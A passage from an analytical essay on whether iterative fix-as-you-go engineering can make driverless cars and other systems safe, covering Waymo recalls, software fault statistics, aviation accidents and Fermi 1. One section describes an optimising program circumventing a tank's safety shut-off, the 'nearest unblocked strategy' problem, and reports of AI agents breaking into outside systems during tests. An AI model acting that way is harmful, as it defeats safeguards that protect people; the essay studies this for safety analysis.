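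These comparisons are a fairly easy test of the bound, because Bishop and Bloomfield based N on the faults already found, adding 50% for the commercial systems. Before release, engineers have to estimate N in other ways, such as from the number of lines of code. A road network has no lines of code to count, so nobody has the value of N needed to calculate the bound for driverless cars.

### Scenarios seen exactly once

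A method from wartime codebreaking estimates the rate of unseen scenarios without needing a value for N. Alan Turing devised it, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It starts from the scenarios that have occurred exactly once.

A scenario with rate r occurs exactly once in T miles with probability rT·e^(−rT). Adding this up over all scenarios gives the expected number seen once, n₁:

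E[n₁] = Σ r_i·T·e^(−r_i·T) = T × R(T)

R(T) is the combined rate of the scenarios that have not occurred yet, so n₁/T estimates it. A birdwatcher in an unfamiliar forest can reason the same way. If she has seen most of the species in her notebook only once, the next bird may well be new to her, but if she has seen every species many times, it probably won't be.

In both of Koopman's cases, a billion miles would produce about 1,000 surprises if nobody fixed anything. With 100 scenarios, each would occur about ten times and probably none exactly once, so the estimated rate of unseen surprises would be zero. With 100,000 scenarios, about 990 would occur once and five twice. Dividing 990 by a billion miles gives the correct rate of one unseen surprise per 1.01 million miles.

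The two cases differ long before the end of the test. After 100 million miles, both cars would have had about 100 surprises. In the first case, about 37 scenarios would have occurred once and 26 more than once. In the second, nearly all 100 surprises would be scenarios that had occurred only once. The typical error of the estimate is about √(n₁ + 2n₂)/T, where n₂ is the number of scenarios seen exactly twice. At 100 million miles, this error is 23 per cent of the estimate in the first case and 10 per cent in the second.

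Kaplan and Garrick also estimated the rate of unlisted scenarios, using a record in which none had yet occurred. Good and Turing's method can use a record in which new scenarios keep appearing. It assumes that scenarios occur independently at steady rates, which may differ from one scenario to another, and that the next stretch of driving resembles the last. Both methods estimate only the frequency of unlisted scenarios, not their severity.

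The estimate depends on a judgment about which events count as the same scenario. A person who treats the mattress and the sofa as different scenarios will get a higher estimate than one who does not. Fixing scenarios also distorts the count, because if engineers fix every scenario the first time they see it, each one appears on their list of failures exactly once, even in Koopman's first case. To avoid this, they would have to keep counting a scenario after the fix, including every time the car handled it correctly.

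### Failure rates of real software

E. N. Adams of IBM spent many years compiling data on how often individual software faults caused failures, and published the results in 1984. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) summarises them. In every major IBM product, failure rates varied enormously between faults. In stable products, the most troublesome faults each caused a failure about every 18 months, while the least troublesome each caused one less than once in 5,000 years. More than half of the faults each caused a failure less than once in 1,500 years. Removing over 60 per cent of the faults could therefore reduce the failure rate by less than 3 per cent.

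A fault that causes a failure every 18 months on average causes as many failures as about 3,300 faults that each cause one every 5,000 years. An engineer who picked faults from the list at random would therefore waste most of the effort, while one who fixed faults only after they caused failures would tend to reach those that cause the most failures first. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a fairly small number of high-rate faults, found early in a product's life.

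IBM's products thus had a great many rare faults, but these together caused few of the failures, so they did not form a long tail. This is good evidence that Koopman's second case is not inevitable, but weaker evidence about faults that nobody had found, which could not appear individually in the data. The figures also do not distinguish harmless failures from disastrous ones.

Siemens found a similar pattern in its telecommunications software. Wagner and Fischer (2016), in *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates*, describe projects in which each fault's rate was roughly a fixed fraction of the rate of the next most frequent one, and cite a NASA study that found the same. Suppose that fraction were 0.9. The sum for R(T) would then be about 9.5/T once the most frequent faults were gone, so ten times as much use would cut the failure rate by a factor of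 ten. That is much better than the lack of improvement in Koopman's second case, though each further tenfold cut requires ten times as much exposure as the last. When Wagner and Fischer tested their model on several projects, it predicted failures fairly consistently, but at least one rival model did better on each project.

All of this evidence comes from conventional programs. A driverless car also has to deal with whatever happens on the street, and Adams's data cannot show how varied that is.

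### Waymo's run of recalls

Waymo's recalls are a partial public record of hazards found on real roads and fixed. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* counted the school-bus recall of December 2025 as the company's fourth in two years. Waymo filed at least four more by the end of November 2026.

One of the earlier recalls concerned chains, gates and similar barriers. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo reported 16 collisions with them between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. It improved the software gradually and finished installing the final update on 26 December 2024. If all 16 collisions count as one fault, Waymo fixed it well after the first collision, and the d in Bishop and Bloomfield's formula would be closer to 16 than to 1.

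Waymo reacted much faster to flooding. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to a flooded section, detected that the water might be impassable, and slowed down but kept going. That same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where such floods were more likely. It was still working on the final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May.

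The construction-zone recall shows how hard it can be to tell one scenario from another. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway works. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started to resume freeway service on 25 June.

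In November the problem came back in some form. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred the cars from its freeways after further incidents in construction zones, and that Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide. Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One was for cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, a fault Waymo had no remedy for yet. The other followed a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for that fault on 6 November.

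The ramp signs, the cones and the closed lanes could count as three scenarios, each new when it appeared, which would suggest a long tail. They could equally count as one scenario, "the car drives where the road is closed", which would suggest a common problem that Waymo has failed to fix more than once because its fixes were too narrow. The filings do not show which reading is right.

### Recalls, mileage and crashes

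Like the count of school-bus violations, the number of recalls depends on how far the cars drive. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives Waymo's total as 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, including 50 million since the end of March. That is about 3.8 million miles a week, nearly twice the two million that NHTSA estimated in October 2025. If the rate of surprises per mile had stayed the same, twice the driving would have produced about twice as many recalls a year. This roughly matches Waymo's record of four recalls in two years and then four in the next year. These numbers are much too small to establish a trend, but they show that recalls can become more frequent without the cars becoming more dangerous.

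The kind of driving Waymo does has also changed. It expanded freeway service only in 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The cars had driven many millions of miles on city streets, but this gave them hardly any exposure to closed freeway ramps. Bishop and Bloomfield would therefore expect a burst of freeway problems in 2026, as happens when a system is used in new conditions. The burst could subside once Waymo has found the common problems.

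Crash statistics, which measure something different from recalls, favour Waymo. Clubic reports that Waymo calculates its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes in the five areas it analysed than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,025. For serious or fatal injuries, the reduction was 95 per cent, or about three crashes instead of 58.

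The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently reached similar conclusions from about 50 million earlier miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the institute's figures as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, however, the institute found that Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent above that of human drivers.

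These totals are evidence about the long tail because they include crashes from every scenario, listed or not. On the streets in the comparison, all the rare scenarios together caused at most about 185 injury crashes in 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars face a long tail there, it has so far caused less harm than the ordinary failings of human drivers.

The totals do not cover every kind of driving, however. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where much of the recent trouble has occurred, and covers places with almost no snow. According to Clubic, Waymo also has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Koopman assumes one critical mishap per 100 million miles, and at that rate even an average driver would have had fewer than three in the distance Waymo has covered. If severity is heavy-tailed, there is least data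 on the crashes that matter most.

Crash statistics also omit near misses. An Arizona newspaper's report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, found no Phoenix incidents related to freeway construction in NHTSA's crash data, although Waymo's recall filing describes six cars driving into freeway construction zones there. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Koopman objects that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down such edge cases.

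The recalls cover very different situations, but this is only weak evidence of a long tail, because a short run of different problems is likely under either of Koopman's cases. If eight recalls were random draws from equally likely scenarios, all eight would be different 75 per cent of the time with 100 scenarios and almost always with 100,000. Successful fixes weaken the evidence further, because a scenario that Waymo has fixed cannot cause a second recall, so the list would consist of different problems in both cases.

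Recalls are also hard to use for counting scenarios. Waymo's filings group as many as 16 events under one heading, and they omit software changes that never led to a recall. Some recalls do not concern a rare situation that the cars had not encountered before. The school-bus fault, for example, came from a software update.

A longer record of failures would help less than one might hope. Miller's 1991 report to NASA, *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, includes a paper with Ariela Sofer on predicting future failures from past ones. If use is steady and every fix is perfect, the failure rate must fall, and do so more and more slowly. Sofer and Miller calculated which futures are compatible with a given past under those two conditions. The possibilities range from a straight-line fall to zero to a rate that stays at its present level for good. Stronger mathematical conditions narrow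 the range, but virtually any curve that falls in this smooth way could come from some set of faults.

To distinguish a long tail of rare scenarios from a few persistent problems, an analyst would need a count of encounters with each kind of situation, like the one NHTSA requested for school buses, and the mileage on each kind of road. Public data fall well short of that. According to Infobae, IIHS president David Harkey has warned that the current data collection system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

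## Whether fixing problems one at a time can make a system safe

Public data do not yet show whether driverless cars face a long tail of dangerous scenarios. Some critics of finding and fixing argue on more general grounds that it cannot make such a system safe, however long engineers keep at it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Much of the risk lies in rare scenarios.
2. Each fix covers only its own scenario.
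3. People discover most scenarios only when they occur.
4. Some scenarios are intolerable even once.

The premises lead to the conclusion in two separate ways. If the first three are true, fixing problems one at a time is too slow, because engineers wait a long time for each rare scenario and gain almost nothing by fixing it. If the last two are true, engineers learn about a scenario from the event they needed to prevent, so the fix comes too late. This second argument needs only one such scenario, so it doesn't depend on a long tail.

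### A fire insurer with enormous claims

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), considers both fixing foreseen hazards and covering unforeseen ones in the blog post *What's Hard About Long Tails?*. He starts with a fire insurance company that earns $2.5 million a month. It faces claims of around $5 million about once a year and around $25 million about once in ten years. In general, claims of around N million dollars come every N^1.5 months. Wentworth calculates that the company's expected profit in a random month is minus infinity.

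The company then starts to investigate big fires and prevent similar ones. Large fires tend to have different causes from small ones, so stopping the once-a-year fires does little to prevent the once-a-decade ones. After some decades the company has eliminated 95 per cent of fires, yet Wentworth says that its expected profit is still minus infinity. He thinks it may even be worse off, because the fires it eliminated were "warning bells" for the disastrous ones. He concludes that fixing problems as they come up cannot handle a long tail, though he is more confident in this conclusion than in any particular model.

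The infinite loss does not follow from his figures. The natural reading is that claims of *at least* N million dollars come every N^1.5 months. That gives 11 months for $5 million and 125 months for $25 million, which matches the text. The probability that a month's claims exceed N million dollars is then

P(X > N) = N^(−1.5)

This is the power law from the discussion of heavy-tailed severity, with a = 1.5, so its mean is 1.5/(1.5 − 1) = 3. The company pays out $3 million a month on average and loses half a million. This assumes the law holds down to $1 million, but Wentworth claims it only for large N. If ordinary months cost less than the law implies, the company might make a profit.

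The post's mathematical note instead describes a probability *density* proportional to 1/x^k with k between 1 and 2, which does have an infinite mean. But a density describes claims in a narrow band, such as $25 million to $26 million. If claims in that band alone came every 125 months, claims of $25 million or more would come every two and a half months, not once a decade.

With a = 1.5, the company's prevention work is worth a great deal. Suppose it eliminates the claims in the cheapest 95 per cent of months, those with totals below about $7.4 million. The share of the expected loss that comes from totals above x is x^(1−a), so 37 per cent of the loss remains. The result depends strongly on a:

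| Tail exponent a | Share of expected loss left after eliminating the cheapest 95% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 1.5 | 37% |
| 1.1 | 76% |

At 37 per cent, expected claims fall from $3 million to $1.1 million a month. The average loss of $500,000 becomes an average profit of $1.4 million, before the cost of prevention.

However, claims of $100 million or more still come once in 1,000 months, or about 83 years. If a bill of that size would bankrupt the company, its work has made ordinary years more profitable without making bankruptcy less likely. So a weaker version of Wentworth's claim still holds after the correction. Fixing the frequent problems can remove most of the expected loss without changing the probability of the worst outcome.

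### Bounded losses and lost warnings

Several commenters on the post objected that real losses have a limit. One calculated that every building the company insured would burn down only once in a million months, at a cost of perhaps $10 billion, and concluded that the company was profitable. Another pointed out that claims could have followed a power law perfectly so far even if liability has a hard limit, so nobody can extrapolate the law from small claims to enormous ones.

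They are right about the limit, but it makes little difference to this company. With a = 1.5, a cap of $10 billion lowers the expected claims from $3 million a month to $2.98 million. If the density reading were correct, with k = 1.5, the cap would reduce the expected claims from infinity to $199 million a month, which would still ruin the company. Wentworth accepted in the discussion that the size of events is usually bounded, but replied that long tails mostly cause trouble through large numbers of unrelated rare events, each with limited consequences. He made an exception for risks to humanity's survival.

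Another commenter asked why preventing small fires would remove any warning of a supervolcano eruption, since the two are unrelated. The objection is good because small fires give little warning of large ones if their causes differ, as Wentworth assumes. If they share a cause, the small fires do give warning, but removing that cause prevents large fires too.

The company loses a warning only when a fix stops the small event without removing the cause it shares with a larger accident. Suppose the pump at the solvent tank vibrates and keeps cracking a small joint, which drips on the floor. A tray under the joint would keep the floor dry, but the vibration would continue until it broke the main pipe, and the operators would have no puddle to warn them. A better mounting for the pump would prevent both leaks.

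### A hundred subsystems

The second half of Wentworth's post is about many rare events rather than a few enormous ones. He argues that once the makers of a driverless car have fixed the easy problems, the remaining failures come from interactions between half a dozen subsystems. For a car with 100 subsystems, he counts 100⁶, or a trillion, places where a problem could occur. If 30 per cent of problems are of this kind, engineers could spend millions of hours fixing them one by one without noticeably reducing the total.

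The figure of 100⁶ counts the same six subsystems again for every order in which someone might list them, and it includes lists that repeat a subsystem. The number of distinct sets of six is

C(100, 6) = 100!/(6! × 94!) = 1,192,052,400

That is about 1.2 billion, over 800 times fewer. If order matters, as it would for a fault that appears only when signals arrive in a certain sequence, the number is 858 billion, close to Wentworth's. His point holds for either figure, because at one hour per fix, a million hours of work would cover less than 0.1% of even the 1.2 billion sets.

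The number of possible problems doesn't measure how often any of them happens. One commenter wrote that a large number of possible failures "doesn't make them likely, just numerous". The commenter thought real failures look more like software mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. Wentworth replied that if one such mistake can endanger a car, the car is so badly engineered that its makers have not even reached the long tail. He noted that human drivers have backup rules, such as "don't hit things", that work even when the driver misidentifies something.

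Evidence from other fields is mixed. IBM's software had thousands of very rare faults, but together they caused few of the failures. In contrast, Wentworth's earlier post, *Value of the Long Tail*, describes an attempt to automate mortgage processing in which rare problems mattered a great deal. One house was having its roof repaired, and the title to another still named a former spouse. Each oddity was rare, but most loans had at least one, and once a person had to look at a loan, automating the rest of the work brought little benefit. Even with only 300 such oddities, each affecting one loan in 250 independently of the others, about 70 per cent of loans would have at least one.

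Whether rare scenarios account for much of the risk therefore depends on the system, and can't be determined by counting combinations. Wentworth's 30 per cent is also an assumption, and even if it is right, the engineers could fix the other 70 per cent of the problems. If they did, and all the problems were equally frequent and serious, the car would fail about a third as often.

Testing a system and fixing the problems found can make it safe enough in some fields but not in others. One commenter agreed that much of a product's value lies in the tail, meaning that people will use the product only when its failure rate is below some very low threshold. Testing and fixing could improve a car from one failure in a million miles to one in three million, but not to one in 100 million.

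The same disagreement arose over ordinary software. One commenter observed that the big technology companies write buggy programs, fix the problems as they come up, and create enormous value. Wentworth agreed, but said these programs are not highly reliable and do not need to be. He argued that the companies would have been sued out of business years ago if even one in a hundred of their bugs killed somebody.

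Engineers also have some control over how much each fix covers. Every subsystem belongs to about 72 million of the 1.2 billion sets. If engineers isolate one subsystem so that it can no longer disturb the others, they eliminate all 72 million, or 6 per cent of the total. Isolating ten subsystems eliminates 48 per cent, which would otherwise take hundreds of millions of individual fixes. Some subsystems cannot be fully isolated, though, because they depend on others, as a car's brakes depend on the sensors that trigger them.

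### What a history of fixes can prove

Aerospace engineers use "fly-fix-fly" to mean operating a system, fixing whatever goes wrong and operating it again. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, criticise companies that use this process as proof of safety. A company might say that its car is safe because it kept testing until it had fixed every bug. By this reasoning, no number of failures can count against the car, because the company can always say that it has fixed the cause or could not reproduce the event.

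To make the claim credible, the company would have to show that it had found the root cause of essentially every failure. AECL's confident repair of a switch after the Hamilton overdose shows how easily engineers can misidentify a root cause. Koopman, Kane and Black consider root causes especially difficult to establish when the fix is to retrain a machine-learning system.

The company would also have to show that its fixes had not introduced new faults. If it relied on road testing alone, it would have to restart its mileage count after every fix. Suppose Waymo changed its safety-relevant software every six weeks, an interval invented for illustration. At 3.8 million miles a week, each version would cover about 23 million miles. Under the 3/n rule, driving that far without a failure would support only a claim of fewer than one failure in 7.6 million miles. To support a claim of fewer than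 one fatal crash in 100 million miles, Waymo would need to drive 300 million miles without one, which would take about 18 months. It could not change the software during that time, so a company that fixes problems promptly could never support the claim through road testing alone.

Koopman, Kane and Black accept arguments that combine road testing with rigorous engineering analysis. The analysis could show, for example, that a new message on the passenger's screen has no effect on the brakes. They also think that fly-fix-fly can improve safety, and that it works best when the system is already nearly perfect and the fixes do not substantially change its design. A long history of fixes is therefore poor evidence on its own that a car is safe, although the car may well be safe.

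In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman is more pessimistic about the fixes themselves. He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the car's training data, even if it is common on the street. Many edge cases are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the post of a stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. Koopman considers the number of such combinations effectively infinite.

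He also warns that retraining may not fix even a known edge case, citing the school district in Austin that tried to help Waymo with its buses. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a system learns to drive largely from examples, with less engineering of the separate steps. When such a system has learned something bad, it can be hard to work out which new examples would correct it. The Austin violations are weak support for this, because the one the NTSB has described in detail followed a remote assistant's mistake.

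Koopman asks whether companies can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the residual risk, not whether they can catch every one. This is close to the threshold idea in the replies to Wentworth. He thinks robotaxis are easily a decade away from that point, if they can reach it at all, and will depend on remote assistants until then. His evidence that they have not reached it is mainly a series of incidents in the news. Going by injury figures from Waymo and the IIHS, robotaxis may already be safer than an average driver on city streets, so his judgement makes more sense for freeways and fatal crashes, where data are scarce.

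### What aviation learned from its accidents

Airline safety is a good test of these arguments because investigators have been studying crashes for decades and flying has become much safer. Barnett and Reig Torra's *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) puts a passenger's risk of death at about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a nearly 40-fold improvement.

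The response to one crash helps explain how this was possible. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their clearance to approach Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Clearer wording for such clearances would have been a local fix. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further and required large airliners to carry a ground proximity warning system, which measures height above the ground by radio and sounds an alarm if the aircraft gets dangerously close. The alarm works whether the pilots have misread a chart, misheard a controller or lost track of their altitude, much as the tank's float switch works whatever caused the overfilling.

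The alarm's radio beam pointed down, so it gave little warning of a steep slope ahead. In 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, seconds after the alarm sounded, and 159 people died. Regulators later required a newer system that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can warn about mountains ahead. Each of these measures covered a whole class of accidents, which contradicts the premise that a fix covers only its own scenario.

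The TWA crash also counts against the premise that people discover scenarios only when they occur, at least if "occur" means a fatal accident. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not hear about it. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system that let the whole industry learn from such near misses.

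A reader of Koopman's essay suggests the same approach for driverless cars. The reader notes that minor incidents in aviation often outnumber serious ones by several orders of magnitude. For every Waymo car that got stuck in floodwater, several others probably drove through shallower water without trouble, and a company that studied those could deal with flooding sooner.

Accident investigation does not explain the whole factor of 40, because engines, simulators and weather forecasts improved over the same decades. Airliners also undergo rigorous certification before they carry passengers, so they start much closer than most systems to the "nearly perfect" point that Koopman, Kane and Black describe. Koopman writes that the aviation industry fixed problems as it found them in its early days, but that aviation would never have become so safe by waiting for crashes.

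Aviation's safety record is harder to reconcile with Wentworth's flat statement that fixing problems one at a time cannot handle long tails, unless aviation never had much of a long tail. That is possible, since airliners fly between prepared runways with trained crews and air traffic control, and a city street is far more varied. Aviation also benefited because one instrument can detect that a plane is too close to the ground, whatever the reason. A driverless car can likewise stop for any large object in its path, but no single instrument detects that a lane is closed.

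Even in aviation, a narrow response to a first crash can fail. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to counteract the fault but let the model keep flying. In March 2019 the same fault brought down a second 737 MAX, killing 157 people.

### When the first occurrence costs too much

Suppose every scenario has to happen once before anyone fixes it, and each first occurrence causes a loss of L. With N scenarios, the total loss is N × L. The rates at which the scenarios occur determine only how quickly the losses accumulate. For 100 classes of air crash with 100 deaths each, the total is 10,000 deaths. For 100,000 unrelated scenarios with 100 deaths each, it would be ten million. Broad fixes reduce the total by lowering N, and near-miss reports reduce it by lowering L.

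When a single failure can destroy a company, the company has to search for scenarios that have never happened. In the discussion of *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, one participant gave the example of Knight Capital, once the largest high-frequency trader in American shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software deployment sent unintended orders to the real market. Engineers corrected the problem about 45 minutes later, but the losses had already ruined the company. The participant had worked at another trading firm, which tested its software more thoroughly than any other employer they had known, because everybody there knew that one bug could end the business.

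Wentworth applies the same reasoning to AI in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. In most technical fields, he writes, people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it until it works. He argues that if this process works for AI alignment, humanity probably survives, so people who worry about extinction should concentrate on cases where it fails.

This argument is about where to direct effort and does not show that such cases are likely. It also depends on the assumption that people usually fix the problems they can see. Nobody dealt with the failing level transmitter at Buncefield, which shows that a visible, fixable hazard can still lead to a disaster.

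### When something searches for the gaps

A commenter on Wentworth's first post expected AI systems to keep making stupid mistakes, some perhaps fatal, but thought it would be very hard for a mistake to wipe out humanity. The commenter argued that only a system trying to cause a catastrophe of that size could do so. With no earlier example to learn from, the system would have to be very good at handling unfamiliar situations, so it should also handle the long tail. The commenter compared such a system to a person, who can usually do a new task after a short explanation, or at least knows when the risk of error is too high.

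The commenter also raised the main counterargument, that a system could handle unfamiliar situations skilfully while pursuing the wrong goal in them. Wentworth roughly agreed and referred to another of his posts, *Alignment as Translation*. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary, the post argues that as AI systems come to know almost everything, the hard part becomes telling them what to do, because their concepts differ from those of their users. Wentworth holds that even perfect prediction would leave many rare cases in which a system translates the instruction wrongly. He nevertheless estimated at least a 20 per cent chance that AI systems turn out aligned by default. Neither offered data, and by the end they broadly agreed that current knowledge does not justify confidence.

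A fix also gives less protection when a system skilfully pursues the wrong goal. The calculations about fires and test miles assume that scenarios occur at random. Under that assumption, a gap that nobody meets in a billion miles is a small risk. Attackers, however, look for gaps deliberately. An optimiser, a program that searches possible actions for the one with the highest score, will also find a gap if it offers the highest score and the search is good enough. The gap's frequency under random use then no longer measures the risk.

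Arbital, an online encyclopaedia that covers AI alignment, calls one form of this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". When designers forbid the action that a system rates highest, the action it rates next highest may be almost the same, changed just enough to fall outside the ban.

Suppose the owners of the solvent tank let a program run the pump at night. Of 1,000 possible ways to fill the tank, the program picks the one that moves the most solvent. The best of the 990 safe ways moves 100 cubic metres. The other ten override a safeguard, for instance by resetting the shut-off each time it trips, and move between 101 and 110 cubic metres. Whenever the engineers find a dangerous way, they block it.

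| Dangerous ways blocked | Dangerous nights if the choice is random | Dangerous nights if the program chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | every night |
| 5 | 1 in 199 | every night |
| 9 | 1 in 991 | every night |
| 10 | none | none |

By the usual measure, the first nine fixes have made the tank about ten times safer. But with the program in charge, they have not changed the number of dangerous nights, because the program moves to the next method on its list.

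Fixes help more if the search is weak. Suppose the program examines only 100 of the available ways each night, picked at random. It finds at least one dangerous way on about 65 per cent of nights before the fixes, and on about 10 per cent after nine of them. This benefit shrinks as the program improves and examines more ways. Fixes can also help against human attackers, who have limited time and may give up or go elsewhere if gaps become hard to find.

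The nine fixes also reduce how much the program gains by choosing a dangerous method. The best dangerous method originally beat the best safe one by ten cubic metres, and now beats it by one. If the engineers deducted two cubic metres from the score whenever a safeguard tripped, the program would now choose a safe method, provided the remaining dangerous one trips a safeguard. Before the fixes, this deduction would have been far too small.

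Searches of this kind have happened in practice. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

Random testing could falsely reassure the engineers here. If one of 991 ways were still dangerous and they tried 300 at random, they would have a 74 per cent chance of missing it. By the 3/n rule, they could then claim a failure rate below 1 per cent, but the program would still use the dangerous way on its first night. To find out whether their fixes work, they would have to let the program, or something at least as good at searching, look for a way round them while the tank is full of water.

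## How fixes create new hazards

A fix can stop the scenario it was designed for and still leave the system more dangerous, because it changes other things too. A *side effect* of a fix is any change in risk other than the intended one. Some side effects reduce risk. For example, the float switch on the solvent tank would also have caught the unforeseen overflow with the lighter solvent. But the switch could also cause harm in at least five ways.

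| How the fix causes harm | What might happen at the tank |
|---|---|
| The added part fails | The switch's wiring wears through and sparks in the solvent vapour. |
| It interacts with other parts | The switch stops the pump so abruptly that a pressure surge bursts a hose. |
| It moves the risk elsewhere | The pump stops early, and a lorry still half full of solvent has to wait in the street. |
| People change their behaviour | The operator trusts the switch and stops watching the level. |
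| Added complexity hides problems | The switch catches every overfill, so nobody notices that the gauge has been wrong for months. |

The switch may still be worth having, since these events could be far rarer than the overflows it prevents. Each of the five has caused trouble in real systems, or at least people have argued at length about whether it did.

### A safety plate in the coolant

Fermi 1, a nuclear reactor in Michigan, used liquid sodium as coolant. The sodium entered at the bottom of the reactor vessel, where a steel cone turned the flow upwards through holes in a support plate and into the fuel. Late in construction, engineers screwed six triangular plates of zirconium, each about a millimetre thick, onto the cone.

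The plates were a precaution against a meltdown. In *Meltdown Proof*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2013) explains that if the coolant stopped flowing, molten fuel would fall onto the cone. Zirconium has a higher melting point than steel, so the plates would help the fuel spread out and cool. In a later post, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, Lochbaum (2016) adds that engineers also feared the fuel might collect in one place and restart the chain reaction.

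On 5 October 1966 the operators were slowly raising the reactor's power. According to *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work* (Tashimo, 1970), they noticed at 31 megawatts of heat that the control rods were further out than normal, several fuel assemblies were too hot and radioactive fission products had appeared. They shut the reactor down. Fuel had melted in two assemblies because a loose plate was blocking their coolant.

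The operating company could not be certain which plate was responsible. In March 1968 it removed a battered plate from the bottom of the vessel and tested it in a water loop with a copy of the support plate. Costello (1968), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, reports that melting would have required blockages of about 95 per cent at both assemblies. The recovered plate blocked one opening by up to 92 per cent but its neighbour by only 30 per cent. A slightly flattened copy of the recovered plate blocked both by 97 per cent. Costello took this as reasonable confirmation that the recovered plate was responsible, since rough handling during removal could have changed its shape.

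That November, engineers drained the vessel and found that a second plate had come loose. It was flatter than the first and lay across four of the openings. In a later report with the same title, Costello (1969) judged the second plate more likely to have caused the damage. The company could act without knowing which plate was responsible, because taking out all the remaining plates removed the hazard either way.

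The plates could help only in an accident that might never happen, but they were exposed to fast-flowing sodium whenever the pumps ran. Lochbaum writes that later analysis found the complete loss of flow to be impossible. If so, the plates had no benefit to justify even a tiny chance of their coming loose.

The response to earlier warning signs also contributed to the accident. In June 1966 the sodium leaving some assemblies was 20 to 25 per cent hotter than elsewhere, and in August it was 40 to 47 per cent hotter. Staff suspected faulty thermometers and moved some fuel assemblies to check. If they had investigated further before restarting the reactor, the loose plate might have required a repair but damaged no fuel.

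### Software that trusted one sensor

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them higher and further forward. When the nose was high relative to the oncoming air, the engine casings produced extra lift, so the pilot needed less force than expected to pull the nose up further. Certification rules require the controls to get heavier as the aircraft approaches a stall, when the wings lose much of their lift. Boeing's fix was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

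The first version of MCAS acted only when the plane's angle to the oncoming air and its acceleration were both high, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Test flights then revealed a similar handling problem at low speed, where the acceleration condition would have kept MCAS from acting. Boeing let the software move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time and removed the acceleration condition, so a single faulty angle sensor could then trigger MCAS.

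On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, one sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and the software repeated the command more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same false reading had also set off a stall warning and misleading speed and altitude alerts, so the crew had to diagnose the problem amid several alarms. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted tail movement within seconds.

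Indonesia's accident investigators listed the single sensor, the assumption about pilots and the missing documentation among the contributing factors. The MCAS software responded to the faulty reading as its designers intended. An analysis of MCAS alone, assuming a correct sensor and an undistracted pilot, would have found little wrong with it.

After the second crash, Boeing made MCAS compare both angle-of-attack sensors and act only once each time the angle became too high. It also limited the tail movement to what a pilot could overcome with the control column. These changes kept the original fix but removed its most dangerous interactions, which suggests the fault lay more in how Boeing had connected MCAS to the rest of the aircraft than in the decision to add it.

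### A door that locked out the captain

After hijackers took over four airliners on 11 September 2001, regulators required stronger cockpit doors. The designers foresaw that both pilots might lose consciousness, so they let crew members outside open the door with an emergency code. They also foresaw that a hijacker might force someone to reveal the code, so they let a pilot inside block it.

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit. The co-pilot kept the door locked and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps. The captain tried to break the door down but could not, and all 150 people on board died. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded that the co-pilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately, and that a door built to keep intruders out had also prevented anyone from reaching him in time.

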